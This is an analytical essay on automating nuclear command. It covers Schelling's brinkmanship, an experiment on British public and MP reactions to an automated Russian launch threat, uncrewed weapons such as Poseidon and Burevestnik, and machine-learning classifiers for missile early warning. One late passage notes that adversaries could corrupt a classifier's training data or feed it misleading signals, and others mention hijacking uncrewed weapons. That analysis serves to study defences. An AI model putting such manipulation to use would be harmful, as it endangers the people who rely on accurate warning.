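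In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described another kind of threat, one that "leaves something to chance". The threatener creates a risk of war that neither side fully controls, rather than promising to start one. This is the core of brinkmanship, the deliberate use of shared danger as a bargaining tool. Schelling imagined a black box with a roulette wheel inside that might set off total war on any given day and would keep spinning until the opponent complied. A small risk can be enough. If a government thinks a nuclear strike would be 100 times as bad as giving way, it should give way once resistance adds more than one percentage point to the chance of a strike. But the risk accumulates for both sides, and at 1% a week it reaches about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year.

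Brinkmanship of this kind assumes a real chance of a war that nobody chose. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among security scholars, calls this assumption the theory's foundation and recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning about strategists who deal in abstractions. An automated launch system would make the assumption more realistic. It would combine Schelling's two kinds of threat, since it would be committed to fire if the opponent crossed a line and might also fire by mistake. With older methods, such as predelegation or putting missiles on high alert, somebody still has to choose to launch, whereas a computer would take the cost of retaliation into account only if it were programmed to.

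### Russia invades Estonia in 2030

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people find a threat of automatic launch more believable. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025 and Vladimir Putin still led Russia. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain would be obliged to help defend it.

*Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the wording of three threats:

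- **Ambiguous:** Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and says nothing about nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit:** Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. He would make the final decision.
- **Automated:** Putin makes the same explicit threat but announces that artificial intelligence will launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect the attack. A computer would make the final decision.

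For the explicit threat, participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. For the automated one, they also learned that the launch system was on. They then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not. Finally, they said whether they would support British strikes that crossed the line.

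The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. Everyone read the ambiguous threat, and then about half read the explicit threat and the rest read the automated one. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and used softer wording. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. The third, in October 2024, used the softer wording with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few participants, each MP read all three versions, with the explicit and automated threats in random order.

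### What automation changed

Making the threat explicit had a large effect by itself. In the first study, 35% of participants thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56% after an explicit one, whether automated or not. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they increased support for defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

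The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| Measure | First public study (800) | Second public study (about 1,060) | MPs (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Significantly higher | 38.5% to 39.1%, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Strong opposition up from 10.9% to 20% | Lower, but not significant | Support down about 9 points |
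| Perceived chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross it | Up about 13 points | Significantly higher | 26.3% to 28.2%, not significant |

In the first study, automation did not significantly increase how threatening Russia seemed or support for defence spending. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that both were already so high after any explicit threat that they had little room to rise. A leader who had already decided to make an explicit threat would therefore provoke little further public reaction, at least in Britain, by automating it.

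The results are inconsistent. The public found the automated threat more believable in both studies, but was clearly less willing to cross the line only in the first. MPs were less willing to cross it but did not find the threat more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* omits these differences when it summarizes the results as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

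Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' responses. The MPs' best guess about the risk may have stayed the same, but they may have become less sure of it because nobody can reason with a computer, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that a machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The study did not measure either. Chance is a third possibility. The 9-point fall amounts to about ten MPs, and its p-value is about 0.02, so chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 50. With three independent measures, the probability of at least one such result by chance is about 6%. But the fall is in the same direction as the results of both public studies, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

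The figures also raise a problem for Schelling's theory, which holds that people should back down because crossing the line adds to the risk they already face. In the first study, automation raised the perceived danger of crossing by about 12 points and the perceived danger of not crossing by about 13. The added risk did not grow, yet strong opposition to crossing nearly doubled. The added risk did not grow among MPs either. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might help the threatener, but it should do so only if giving way makes an accident less likely. Participants may have assumed that Russia would switch the machine off once NATO backed down. Or they may have backed away from a frightening situation without comparing the two risks.

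The earlier version contains another sign that belief in the threat was only part of the explanation. In the first study, higher perceived credibility accounted for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line. Whatever caused the rest may also have influenced the MPs.

### From a questionnaire to a crisis

No state has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so researchers have no historical cases to study. An experiment can at least isolate the effect of automation, because participants read stories that are otherwise nearly identical. It shows how people react when they first read about such a threat.

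In a real crisis, a prime minister would have intelligence briefings, military advice, allies to consult and perhaps a private line to Moscow. The government could make threats of its own, and it would know that a wrong decision could kill millions of people, whereas a participant who misjudged the risk lost nothing. The MPs' figures are hard to read as serious forecasts because, taken literally, they mean there was more than a one-in-four chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by accident even if NATO held back. Comparisons between the threats are more trustworthy than the percentages.

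Public and parliamentary opinion can affect the people who make the decision, though few MPs are nuclear experts and most would have no direct part in it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear opponent, and it affected how credible they found other countries' nuclear threats. If voters turned against defending Estonia, a prime minister would probably feel political pressure. The public samples are therefore relevant, though they cannot show how much voters' fears would influence the decision.

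The scenario is limited to one target country and one invader whose leader has a record of nuclear threats. Britain's treaty obligation to Estonia should make the British public harder to scare off than if Estonia were not an ally, while Putin's costly war in Ukraine may make his threats easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz consider the test fair on balance. That seems reasonable for this crisis, but the size of the effect could be quite different in others.

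### Proving that nobody can stop the machine

In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the launch system was on, so participants did not have to wonder whether it was. In practice, proving this would be the hardest part of the threat. Schelling's black box works only if its owner can show the opponent that nothing will stop it. An enemy can see a burnt bridge, but cannot see whether launch software has a hidden override or was changed that morning. A test launch would show that the machine can fire, but not that its owner is unable to stop it. Inspectors checking a treaty against automated launch would face much the same difficulty.

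Leaders have often been tempted to claim, without proof, that their response would be automatic. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling remarked that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles able to reach Washington at the time. Schelling also thought that whatever the United States announced, it would be hard to stop the Soviets from expecting it to reconsider at the last moment.

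Schwartz and Horowitz accept that an opponent must find the claim at least somewhat believable. They suggest that a leader could demonstrate the system, publicly stake their reputation on it, or send private messages. They also argue that the opponent does not need to be certain. For example, suppose NATO thinks there is a 20% chance that Putin would carry out his threat by choice, and a 90% chance that a machine with no override would do so. If NATO thinks there is only a 10% chance that his claim is true, its estimate of the overall risk still rises from 20% to 27%.

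However, a leader who can get that benefit from a false claim has little reason to run the risks of making it true. The leader would do best with a machine that everyone believes is unstoppable but that the leader can secretly stop. Opponents can work this out, so they will discount the claim. The 10% in the example might fall to 1%, and the gain would then almost disappear.

Good intelligence could restore some of the threat's force, as it did in the story, but spies would have to confirm that no override existed anywhere. Even people who worked on Perimeter disagree about whether a machine could have given the system's launch order.

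A real system is also more dangerous if the enemy doubts that it is automatic. Schelling noted that a more automatic threat might carry less risk, because the enemy would have less reason to prolong a war of nerves by testing the threatener's intentions. This holds only if the enemy believes the threat is automatic. If NATO mistook a working machine for a bluff, it might send its aircraft, and Russian leaders could not then stop the launch, even if they thought Estonia was not worth a nuclear war.

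### Weakening "never" on purpose

A leader who threatens automatic launch weakens the never requirement on purpose, to make nuclear use more believable. The leader wants the opponent to believe that a launch could happen when no sane person would order one. Strategic Air Command's practice of keeping bombers ready to escape an attack also made false alarms more dangerous, but only as an unwanted side effect.

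The system in the experiment would badly weaken the "never" side of the tradeoff. It would fire when early-warning sensors reported conventional missiles or strike aircraft, whereas Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions. A false positive could therefore start a nuclear war with no officer in Petrov's position to question it. The leader would have authorized the launch in a sense by switching the system on, but it would still be a mistake.

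The machine would also do little to help meet the always requirement, because the leader may be alive, in contact with the missiles and desperate to call off the launch. It would make the threat more credible by preventing the leader from doing so.

Even a state with hundreds of missiles safe from attack could have this motive, because the safety of its missiles does not make a suicidal threat more believable, though Horowitz and colleagues expected the riskiest automation from states that doubt their ability to retaliate. The temptation is probably greatest for a leader who is losing a confrontation and needs the other side to give way within days. The benefit would be immediate and the opponent would take years to rearm, but the risk of an accident would also begin as soon as the machine was turned on.

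## Uncrewed nuclear delivery vehicles

Uncrewed delivery of nuclear weapons is as old as the ballistic missile. After launch, an intercontinental missile steers itself by measuring its own acceleration or by sighting on stars. It needs no signal from the ground, so an enemy cannot jam its guidance. Its owner also cannot recall it. People make all decisions before launch, and the warhead lands about half an hour later.

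A bomber crew can change course at any point in the flight. From the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command could send its bombers towards the Soviet Union on an uncertain warning, because the crews would turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. A crew can also report what it sees or refuse to attack.

A crew can be both a risk and a safeguard. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine may have nearly started a nuclear exchange without an order, and another officer aboard may have helped to prevent it. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges to force the submarine, B-59, to the surface. It was out of contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, recalled that the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior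 officer who happened to be on the boat, helped to calm him. Other Soviet submariners have disputed Orlov's account.

### Authority that has to last for days

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish launch platforms, such as submarines and bombers, from the delivery vehicles they release. Platforms are meant to return, so a state can send them on patrol, and until now nuclear platforms have carried crews. A delivery vehicle makes a one-way trip, which is short for a missile. Russia is now developing delivery vehicles that could travel for most of a day or longer, so the order to release one would have to remain right for that whole time.

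Suppose that in each hour of a war, a government that has launched a weapon has a 1% chance of getting a good reason to stop it, such as a ceasefire or proof that the warning was false. The chance that this happens before impact is about 0.5% for a missile that flies for half an hour and about 44% for a torpedo that takes 57 hours. If the government can recall the torpedo nine times out of ten, the chance that it arrives despite such a reason falls to about 4%.

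A slow weapon that could be reliably recalled would therefore have some of the advantages of a bomber. If it could not be recalled, its owner would have to negotiate an end to the war while a nuclear strike was still on its way.

The designers also have to decide what the vehicle does if it receives no signal. The American bomber crews were to go home if they heard nothing. But a weapon meant for retaliation may receive no signal because the leaders are dead, which is when its owner most wants it to continue. If it turns back, an enemy can stop the attack by cutting the link, but if it carries on, a broken antenna could make it miss a recall order and carry out a cancelled attack.

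### Poseidon

Poseidon, formerly known as Status-6, is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Vladimir Putin announced it in March 2018. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) reports that he justified it as a response to American missile defences and to the US withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them. A torpedo would pass underneath those defences. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, for use after the first exchange of warheads. It gives a reported length of 24 metres, a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres.

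On 29 October 2025, Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that its reactor had then started and driven it "for a certain duration". He did not say how far it went, how fast or by what route. The Khabarovsk, the first of three submarines designed to carry the weapon, left port for sea trials on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs that Nilsen cites. The submarine can reportedly carry six Poseidons. Russian experts quoted in 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, expect the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030.

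At its reported top speed of 70 knots, a Poseidon would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, or 57 hours from the Barents Sea. Even from near Bermuda it would need more than ten hours. It is unclear whether Russia could recall one. Even the lowest radio frequencies that navies use reach at most a few hundred metres under water, so a Poseidon at its maximum depth would have to rise or use some other channel to receive a message. Horowitz and colleagues add that a recall function could fail or give hackers a way in.

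A Poseidon could wait in the ocean for much longer than it would take to reach its target. Dmitry Boltenkov, an expert quoted by 凤凰网, said that it could lie still until it received a signal to start its mission. There are also reports of a seabed launcher for it. Either arrangement would leave a nuclear weapon at sea with nobody aboard, possibly for months. However, Boltenkov was describing a capability, not an announced plan. Russia is also building submarines to carry the weapon, which suggests that crews will at least take it to sea.

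The Poseidon torpedo would add little to Russia's ability to retaliate. It cannot reach many of the command centres and missile bases that Russia would want to threaten, because they are far from the coast. *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Russia can attack the United States with a large part of its strategic forces even without its new weapons. The torpedo makes more sense as insurance against a future missile shield much better than today's, or as a weapon against ships.

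### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. Russia describes its range as almost unlimited and its flight path as unpredictable, according to The Star's *Russia tested new nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile* (2025). Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, reported that one flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. He also claimed the missile has "guaranteed accuracy against highly protected targets at any distance" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025).

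The distance and time are believable. They imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, close to the estimate of about 925 by Jake Hecla, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026). *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), by Hecla and Scott Kemp, also of MIT, reconstructs the missile from Russian videos, using objects such as a desk and a fire extinguisher for scale. It concludes that the missile is subsonic, is about 9.5 metres long and probably has a turbojet heated by the reactor.

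Much less evidence supports the accuracy claim. The missile flew loops over the Arctic for hours, which is good evidence of endurance but little evidence of how it would find a distant target. The loops also do not show who or what was steering, because a route loaded before launch, a remote operator and onboard software could all produce them. However, Gerasimov said that the missile had completed all "prescribed" manoeuvres, which suggests that people had planned them in advance.

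In principle, a missile with this endurance could circle for a long time while waiting for an order. SOFREP, a military news site, reports that Britain's then chief of defence intelligence, James Hockenhull, named its "near-indefinite loiter time" as the main threat. But patrols would be difficult. Hecla thinks air passes directly through the reactor core, so the missile would leave a trail of radioactive gas wherever it circled.

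Recalling this missile would also be difficult because, unlike a bomber that can land at its base, it would have to bring down a reactor and a warhead somewhere. Liang and Karamitsu report that an explosion connected with a prototype killed five people in August 2019, while Scientific American's *Here's How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* reports at least seven deaths. Many specialists believe the victims were recovering the reactor from the sea after an earlier test.

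Putin said after the October flight that the armed forces still had to work out how to use the missile. Rules for waiting, recall or loss of contact may therefore not exist yet. Russia may be planning more flights. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported in August that both of Russia's aircraft for tracking missile tests had arrived on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya.

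Hecla doubts that the missile would be especially hard to shoot down, and Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, called it "kind of useless". Their criticism is convincing for a first strike, because a subsonic missile would take many hours to arrive. Speed matters less for retaliation, but Russia would then have other weapons that do the same job without the radioactive exhaust.

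### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea announced an underwater drone called Haeil ("tsunami") in March 2023. State media reported that it had cruised for more than 59 hours at depths of 80 to 150 metres and then detonated a test warhead. They said it was meant to destroy ports and groups of warships with a radioactive wave. In April they reported that a second version had travelled 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours. North Korea announced another test in January 2024.

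South Korea's military said the early claims were probably exaggerated or fabricated, and no outsider has verified that the drone can carry a nuclear warhead. If the April figures are right, it travels at about 14 kilometres an hour. That is far too slow to chase a warship, but the drone might reach a South Korean port over several days if it went undetected.

North Korea has more reason than Russia to want such a weapon. Its arsenal is small, its submarines are old and noisy, and state media say the drone can be launched from any coast or port. That fits the hypothesis that states with insecure arsenals accept riskier automation. But the drone may be partly propaganda, which makes it weak evidence for the hypothesis, and state media have not explained what it does if it loses contact.

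### Finding the way and choosing the target

Calling these weapons "autonomous" can mean that they navigate by themselves or that they choose their own targets. Software that has learned to navigate might steer around an obstacle or away from a pursuer on the way to a target that a person has chosen, whereas software that has learned to choose targets would decide what to destroy. A navigation error can also put a warhead in the wrong place, but when a person has chosen the target, people can at least check it before launch.

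The public evidence for the different kinds of automation varies widely:

| Function | Method | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steering to a fixed target | Written rules and onboard sensors | Well documented for ballistic missiles |
| Reverting to wartime targets | A stored list | Reported for Russian missiles in 1996 |
| Evading pursuers | Possibly learned | A Russian press claim about Poseidon, disputed |
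| Choosing a target | Unknown | None for Poseidon as of 2019 |

The claim that Poseidon might use artificial intelligence to avoid anti-submarine forces comes from a 2016 Russian article. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton disagreed and expected its route planning to be simple, and therefore reliable, and its path fairly direct. Sutton's view seems more likely, because a torpedo that travels faster and deeper than most of its pursuers has little need for clever evasion, and its designers could test a simple route much more thoroughly. Putin's and Gerasimov's reported remarks on the October 2025 tests do not mention artificial intelligence.

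Attacking ships could make it harder to avoid letting a torpedo choose its own target. Putin named both coasts and aircraft carrier groups as targets for Poseidon. A torpedo needs only coordinates to reach a port, but a carrier moving at 30 knots can travel 300 nautical miles during a ten-hour approach. The torpedo would need either updated information, which is hard to deliver under water, or the ability to recognise a carrier by itself. If it mistook another ship for the carrier, it could bring a third country into the war. Nobody has shown that Poseidon can recognise a carrier, but a state that wanted to sink moving ships from long range would have a reason to build that ability.

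Russian missiles, by contrast, reportedly default to a fixed list of targets. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Blair reported in 1996 that a Russian missile fired with no flight plan loaded would switch back by itself to its wartime target in the United States. American missiles reportedly had peacetime targets in the middle of the ocean. Either side could restore its wartime targets in about ten seconds.

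The two defaults matter only when somebody launches a missile by accident or without authority. The American missile would fall into the sea, while the Russian one would fly to its old target despite the 1994 agreement. The Russian default helps to meet the always requirement, because crews who are short of time or cut off from headquarters can still hit what the planners intended. Horowitz and colleagues think the ability to retarget so fast made both governments comfortable with the agreement. They also warn that reverting to the old target could turn a mistaken launch into a nuclear war. Blair's report is 30 years old, and it is not publicly known whether Russia has kept the setting.

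### The case for leaving the crew out

The clearest advantage of uncrewed aircraft is endurance. Pilots of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80. With refuelling in the air, engine oil and wear would limit their flight time. People can last longer than this comparison suggests, since two men kept a refuelled Cessna in the air for 64 days in 1958, but they did not have to fight afterwards. An aircraft already in the air is also much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than one on a runway, so its owner would have less reason to launch missiles on a doubtful warning.

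Leaders could also keep uncrewed bombers near a target for days to signal resolve. The drawback is that an opponent would see armed aircraft approaching on radar and would have no crew to ask about their orders. Horowitz and colleagues add that drones may give weaker states a cheaper long-range alternative to bombers, though a cheap aircraft is less likely to survive enemy defences.

Some governments may value uncrewed vehicles more for the control they offer than for their endurance. A ruler who fears a coup could give control of the whole force to a few trusted people, with no pilots or submarine officers who might refuse an order or turn the weapons against the regime. This would make it more certain that an ordered launch happens and prevent a mutinous crew from using a weapon on its own. It would also remove the last people who could refuse an insane order or question a mistaken one,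 which a dictator may see as an advantage.

### Capture, hacking and errors without a witness

An uncrewed aircraft depends on its communication links and software. Engineers can program it to return home if the links fail, but that works only if the rest of the aircraft is working properly. In 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 stealth drone that had come down on its territory, which exposed secret technology. If the drone had carried a nuclear weapon, Iran would have obtained the weapon as well.

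Hackers can also threaten crewed bombers, but a crew can notice strange behaviour and may be able to switch off the affected system by hand. Cutting an uncrewed vehicle's communication links would block one route of attack, but it would leave others, such as infected maintenance software, and would prevent the owner from recalling the vehicle. In the worst case, which specialists call catalytic escalation, a third party would take over one country's weapon and use it to start a war between that country and another, though Horowitz and colleagues consider this unlikely.

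Software can fail without an attacker. In 2007, when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line, a fault shut down their navigation and some of their fuel and communication systems. The pilots followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. An uncrewed aircraft would need a program for that situation, so its designers would have to foresee a failure that the F-22's designers missed.

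The fault also appeared on all eight aircraft at once. Drones running the same software would probably all make the same mistake, whereas bomber crews might make different ones, and one sensible crew can warn the others. As with two officers or two sensors, adding more drones gives much less protection if they fail together.

### Palomares and Thule

Having crews aboard the bombers did not prevent accidents during the American airborne alert. On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, on the coast of Spain. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. Three of the bombs fell on land, where the conventional explosives in two of them detonated and scattered plutonium over the fields. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took about 80 days to recover it.

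Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in a B-52 near Thule Air Base in Greenland. A crew member had put foam cushions near a heating vent, and they caught fire when the crew turned up the heat. Six of the seven men parachuted to safety. The bomber briefly flew on without them, with four hydrogen bombs aboard, and crashed on the sea ice. The conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and contaminated the area.

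The bomber had been circling Thule to watch over the base's early-warning radar and help prevent a false alarm. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base or a cable had merely failed. Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* that a crash into the base could have cut its communications and destroyed the bomber at the same time. If a bomb on board had also produced a nuclear explosion, commanders in the United States would have seen what looked like a Soviet strike.

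Either kind of accident could also happen to an uncrewed bomber. On a long patrol it would still have to refuel in the air, as the aircraft over Palomares were doing. It would have no cabin to heat, which rules out the fire at Thule, but it could catch fire for other reasons. In both accidents, as at Goldsboro, the crew could do nothing more to prevent a nuclear explosion once the aircraft had broken up, and safety depended on the design of the bombs.

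The accidents are therefore stronger evidence against keeping armed aircraft in the air than against either crewed or uncrewed aircraft. The United States ended its airborne alert in 1968, soon after Thule. A state that put nuclear-armed drones on constant patrol would bring back the practice that led to both crashes, with longer flights and nobody aboard to deal with an emergency.

### American bombers

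The US Air Force has repeatedly said it prefers to have crews on nuclear missions. In its 2013 plan for remotely piloted aircraft, it wrote that a nuclear strike by such aircraft "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that even then it might not consider using them.

Uncrewed nuclear delivery became a practical question with the B-21, a new nuclear-capable bomber that the Pentagon has described as optionally crewed. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the command responsible for nuclear bombers, said of the aircraft, "I like the man in the loop". According to *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (Kahn, 2022), the Air Force has since indicated that the B-21 will carry nuclear weapons only when a human is flying it.

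The United States can maintain this preference because its submarines already give it a secure way to retaliate and it does not need bombers that stay airborne for a week. Russian planners have not ruled out an uncrewed nuclear bomber. In 2012, a Russian air force general said that one might enter service after 2040.

The American restriction is a policy on how the aircraft is used. If engineers complete an uncrewed version for conventional missions, a future government could change the policy much faster than it could build a new bomber. Other countries would also find it hard to check compliance, since an observer on the ground cannot see whether anyone is in the cockpit.

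## Machine learning in early warning and decision support

The most obvious use for machine learning in nuclear command is in early warning, where operators have to pick out missile launches from a mass of harmless heat and movement. US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, according to Space Systems Command, which buys the service's satellites and ground equipment. About 1,200 are false alarms for every one that is real, which leaves five or six real events a month. Operators presumably dismiss nearly all the false alarms at a glance, but each takes some attention, and the number is likely to grow as more satellites go up.

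Northrop Grumman, a defence company, has developed software to reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that it uses properties such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile. The defence news site C4ISRNET reported that the company was building it for the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of American missile-warning satellites, and hoped to deliver it in early 2025. The reduction reported in Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* would still leave about 240 false alarms for each real event. It is unclear how well the software has worked since. In November 2026, Agahi still described its benefits as depending on whether it succeeds.

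### What the United States has disclosed

By the 1970s, American early-warning satellite systems were already recognising the heat of missile plumes automatically (Hays, *On the Precipice*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists, describes rule-based AI that merges data from several command centres for early warning. It adds that the United States is probably exploring machine learning as well.

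Space Operations Command, part of the Space Force, has accepted a new ground system for missile warning that it describes as faster, more accurate and more automated. Engineers can make all of those improvements with hand-written rules, so the system may not use machine learning. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has the more ambitious aim of combining data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources to find connections that analysts might miss.

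US Strategic Command is also developing decision support, meaning software that sorts information or recommends options to a person who still makes the decision. General Anthony Cotton, who then led the command, described the work in October 2024 in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*. He said AI would help leaders decide faster, but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us" (Cotton, 2024). Some people nevertheless took the speech as a proposal to let AI decide on nuclear use. Cotton answered a month later, "That's absolutely not what I said" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *STRATCOM Boss*, 2024).

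In less quoted but more informative parts of the speech, Cotton complained about incompatible data formats, slow approval of new systems and staff who still typed in data by hand. He also asked for research on how the effects of AI models might cascade and on indirect ways AI could enter nuclear decisions. In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use machine learning to speed up human decisions, but needed data scientists to make full use of it.

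Specialists disagree about how much AI is already used in nuclear command and early warning. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre who rejected an American dead hand in 2019, saw no sign of it in nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into these systems. The specialists at the workshop thought AI was already in use, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Much of this disagreement disappears if they counted rule-based software as AI and Shanahan did not. Northrop Grumman's filter is harder to explain this way, because it is machine-learning software for satellites that watch for a nuclear attack.

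Hays, a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, writes that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. It does not seem to be in a hurry to do so. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reported in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It also noted some progress in using AI to protect NC3 against hackers.

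Part of the reason is that much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, according to the workshop report. The report also found no agreed American guidance on where to use AI. Officials can use the delay to write this guidance before the modernised systems arrive.

Secrecy limits all these accounts. Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. This is especially true of Russia and China. The best-documented Russian automation, including Perimeter and the warning computers of 1983, predates modern machine learning.

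### Rules, scores and thresholds

In a rule-based warning system, a designer might write a rule that classifies a heat source as a missile if it exceeds a certain brightness and climbs for 20 seconds. Other engineers can read the rule and object that it will miss a dim missile.

To build a learned classifier, developers collect past events, label each one as a missile or something else, and run a training procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output separates the two groups well. The classifier then scores each new event. Lin notes that people who examine the internal numbers usually cannot turn them into rules they can understand. An officer may therefore see a score of 0.97 without being able to find out why the classifier gave it.

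Somebody still has to choose the threshold score at which the system raises an alarm. Suppose that with a low threshold, the system flags every real launch along with 1,300 false tracks a month. With a higher one, it flags only 65 false tracks a month but misses one real launch in 20. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

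The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. If *p* is the probability that an attack is real, acting on the warning makes sense when

*p* × (cost of ignoring a real attack) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of acting on a false one).

If ignoring a real attack would be nine times as bad as acting on a false alarm, the threshold for treating a warning as real is a 10% probability of attack, and if the reverse is true, it is 90%. The always requirement lowers this threshold and the never requirement raises it, so an engineer can end up settling the tradeoff years before a crisis by choosing one number.

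The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response it triggers. Waking an officer does little harm, so a 1% chance of an attack is enough to justify it, but nowhere near enough to justify a launch. A sensible system therefore sets a low threshold for alerting people and much higher ones for actions that are hard to undo. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command crews started their engines because of bad data, a response roughly midway between waking an officer and launching.

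States may weigh missed attacks and false alarms differently. Lora Saalman found in *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) that Chinese analysts worried more about missing an attack, while most of the Western literature emphasizes false alarms. The Chinese concern made sense for a country with a small arsenal under tight central control, because one undetected strike might have destroyed most of its weapons before anyone could release them. Worrying less about false alarms was also fairly safe, since a force that takes a long time to get ready leaves time to discover that a warning was false.

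Both conditions may be changing. Cotton expected China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030, and a force of that size is harder to disarm, which should make missed attacks less frightening. But if China also keeps more of its missiles ready to fire, it will have less time to catch a false alarm. A classifier tuned never to miss an attack would then be much more dangerous than it was in 2018.

### No attacks to learn from

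For the first few minutes, a missile fired in an attack looks much like one fired in a test. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise launches by training on data from space rockets, missile tests and regional wars. Agahi thinks AI may be good at recognising launches but poor at judging whether a launch is a threat, which requires political and military context. The rockets that set off the alarms of March 1980 and January 1995 were real, so people had to judge whether they were a threat.

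There are almost no examples to learn that judgement from, because nobody has ever attacked a nuclear-armed state with nuclear missiles. Ordinary launches are also scarce. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of launches, testers need about 300 launches without a miss, which takes more than four years at five or six real launches a month. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a thousand would take about 46 years. Recordings of old launches shorten the wait, but many are similar, so they count for less than the same number of independent tests.

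Developers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but a simulation contains only what its designers imagine, and a classifier trained on it will reflect their assumptions. If they imagine that every attack begins with hundreds of missiles, the classifier may give a small attack a low score. Petrov relied on the same assumption in 1983, but he knew he was making it and could weigh it against other evidence, whereas a classifier may learn it without anyone realising.

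Lin argues that one of the main tests of whether an AI application is safe is the availability of "ground truth", a reliable way of checking whether the output was correct. Operators can check a "missile" label within minutes or hours by finding out what took off, but they cannot routinely check an "attack" label until it is clear whether warheads have landed.

A classifier may also do worse in a crisis than in peacetime. Both sides move forces, hold exercises and perhaps jam signals or use new weapons, so the inputs no longer resemble the training examples.

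An adversary can make matters worse by corrupting the system's training data or by feeding it misleading signals once it is in use. Hays warns that even small manipulations could have strategic consequences. An attacker would usually want to hide an attack, but a third party might want to cause a false alarm. Repeated false alarms could also lead officers to ignore the system, which was one of Brown's worries in 1980.

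### How much an alarm proves

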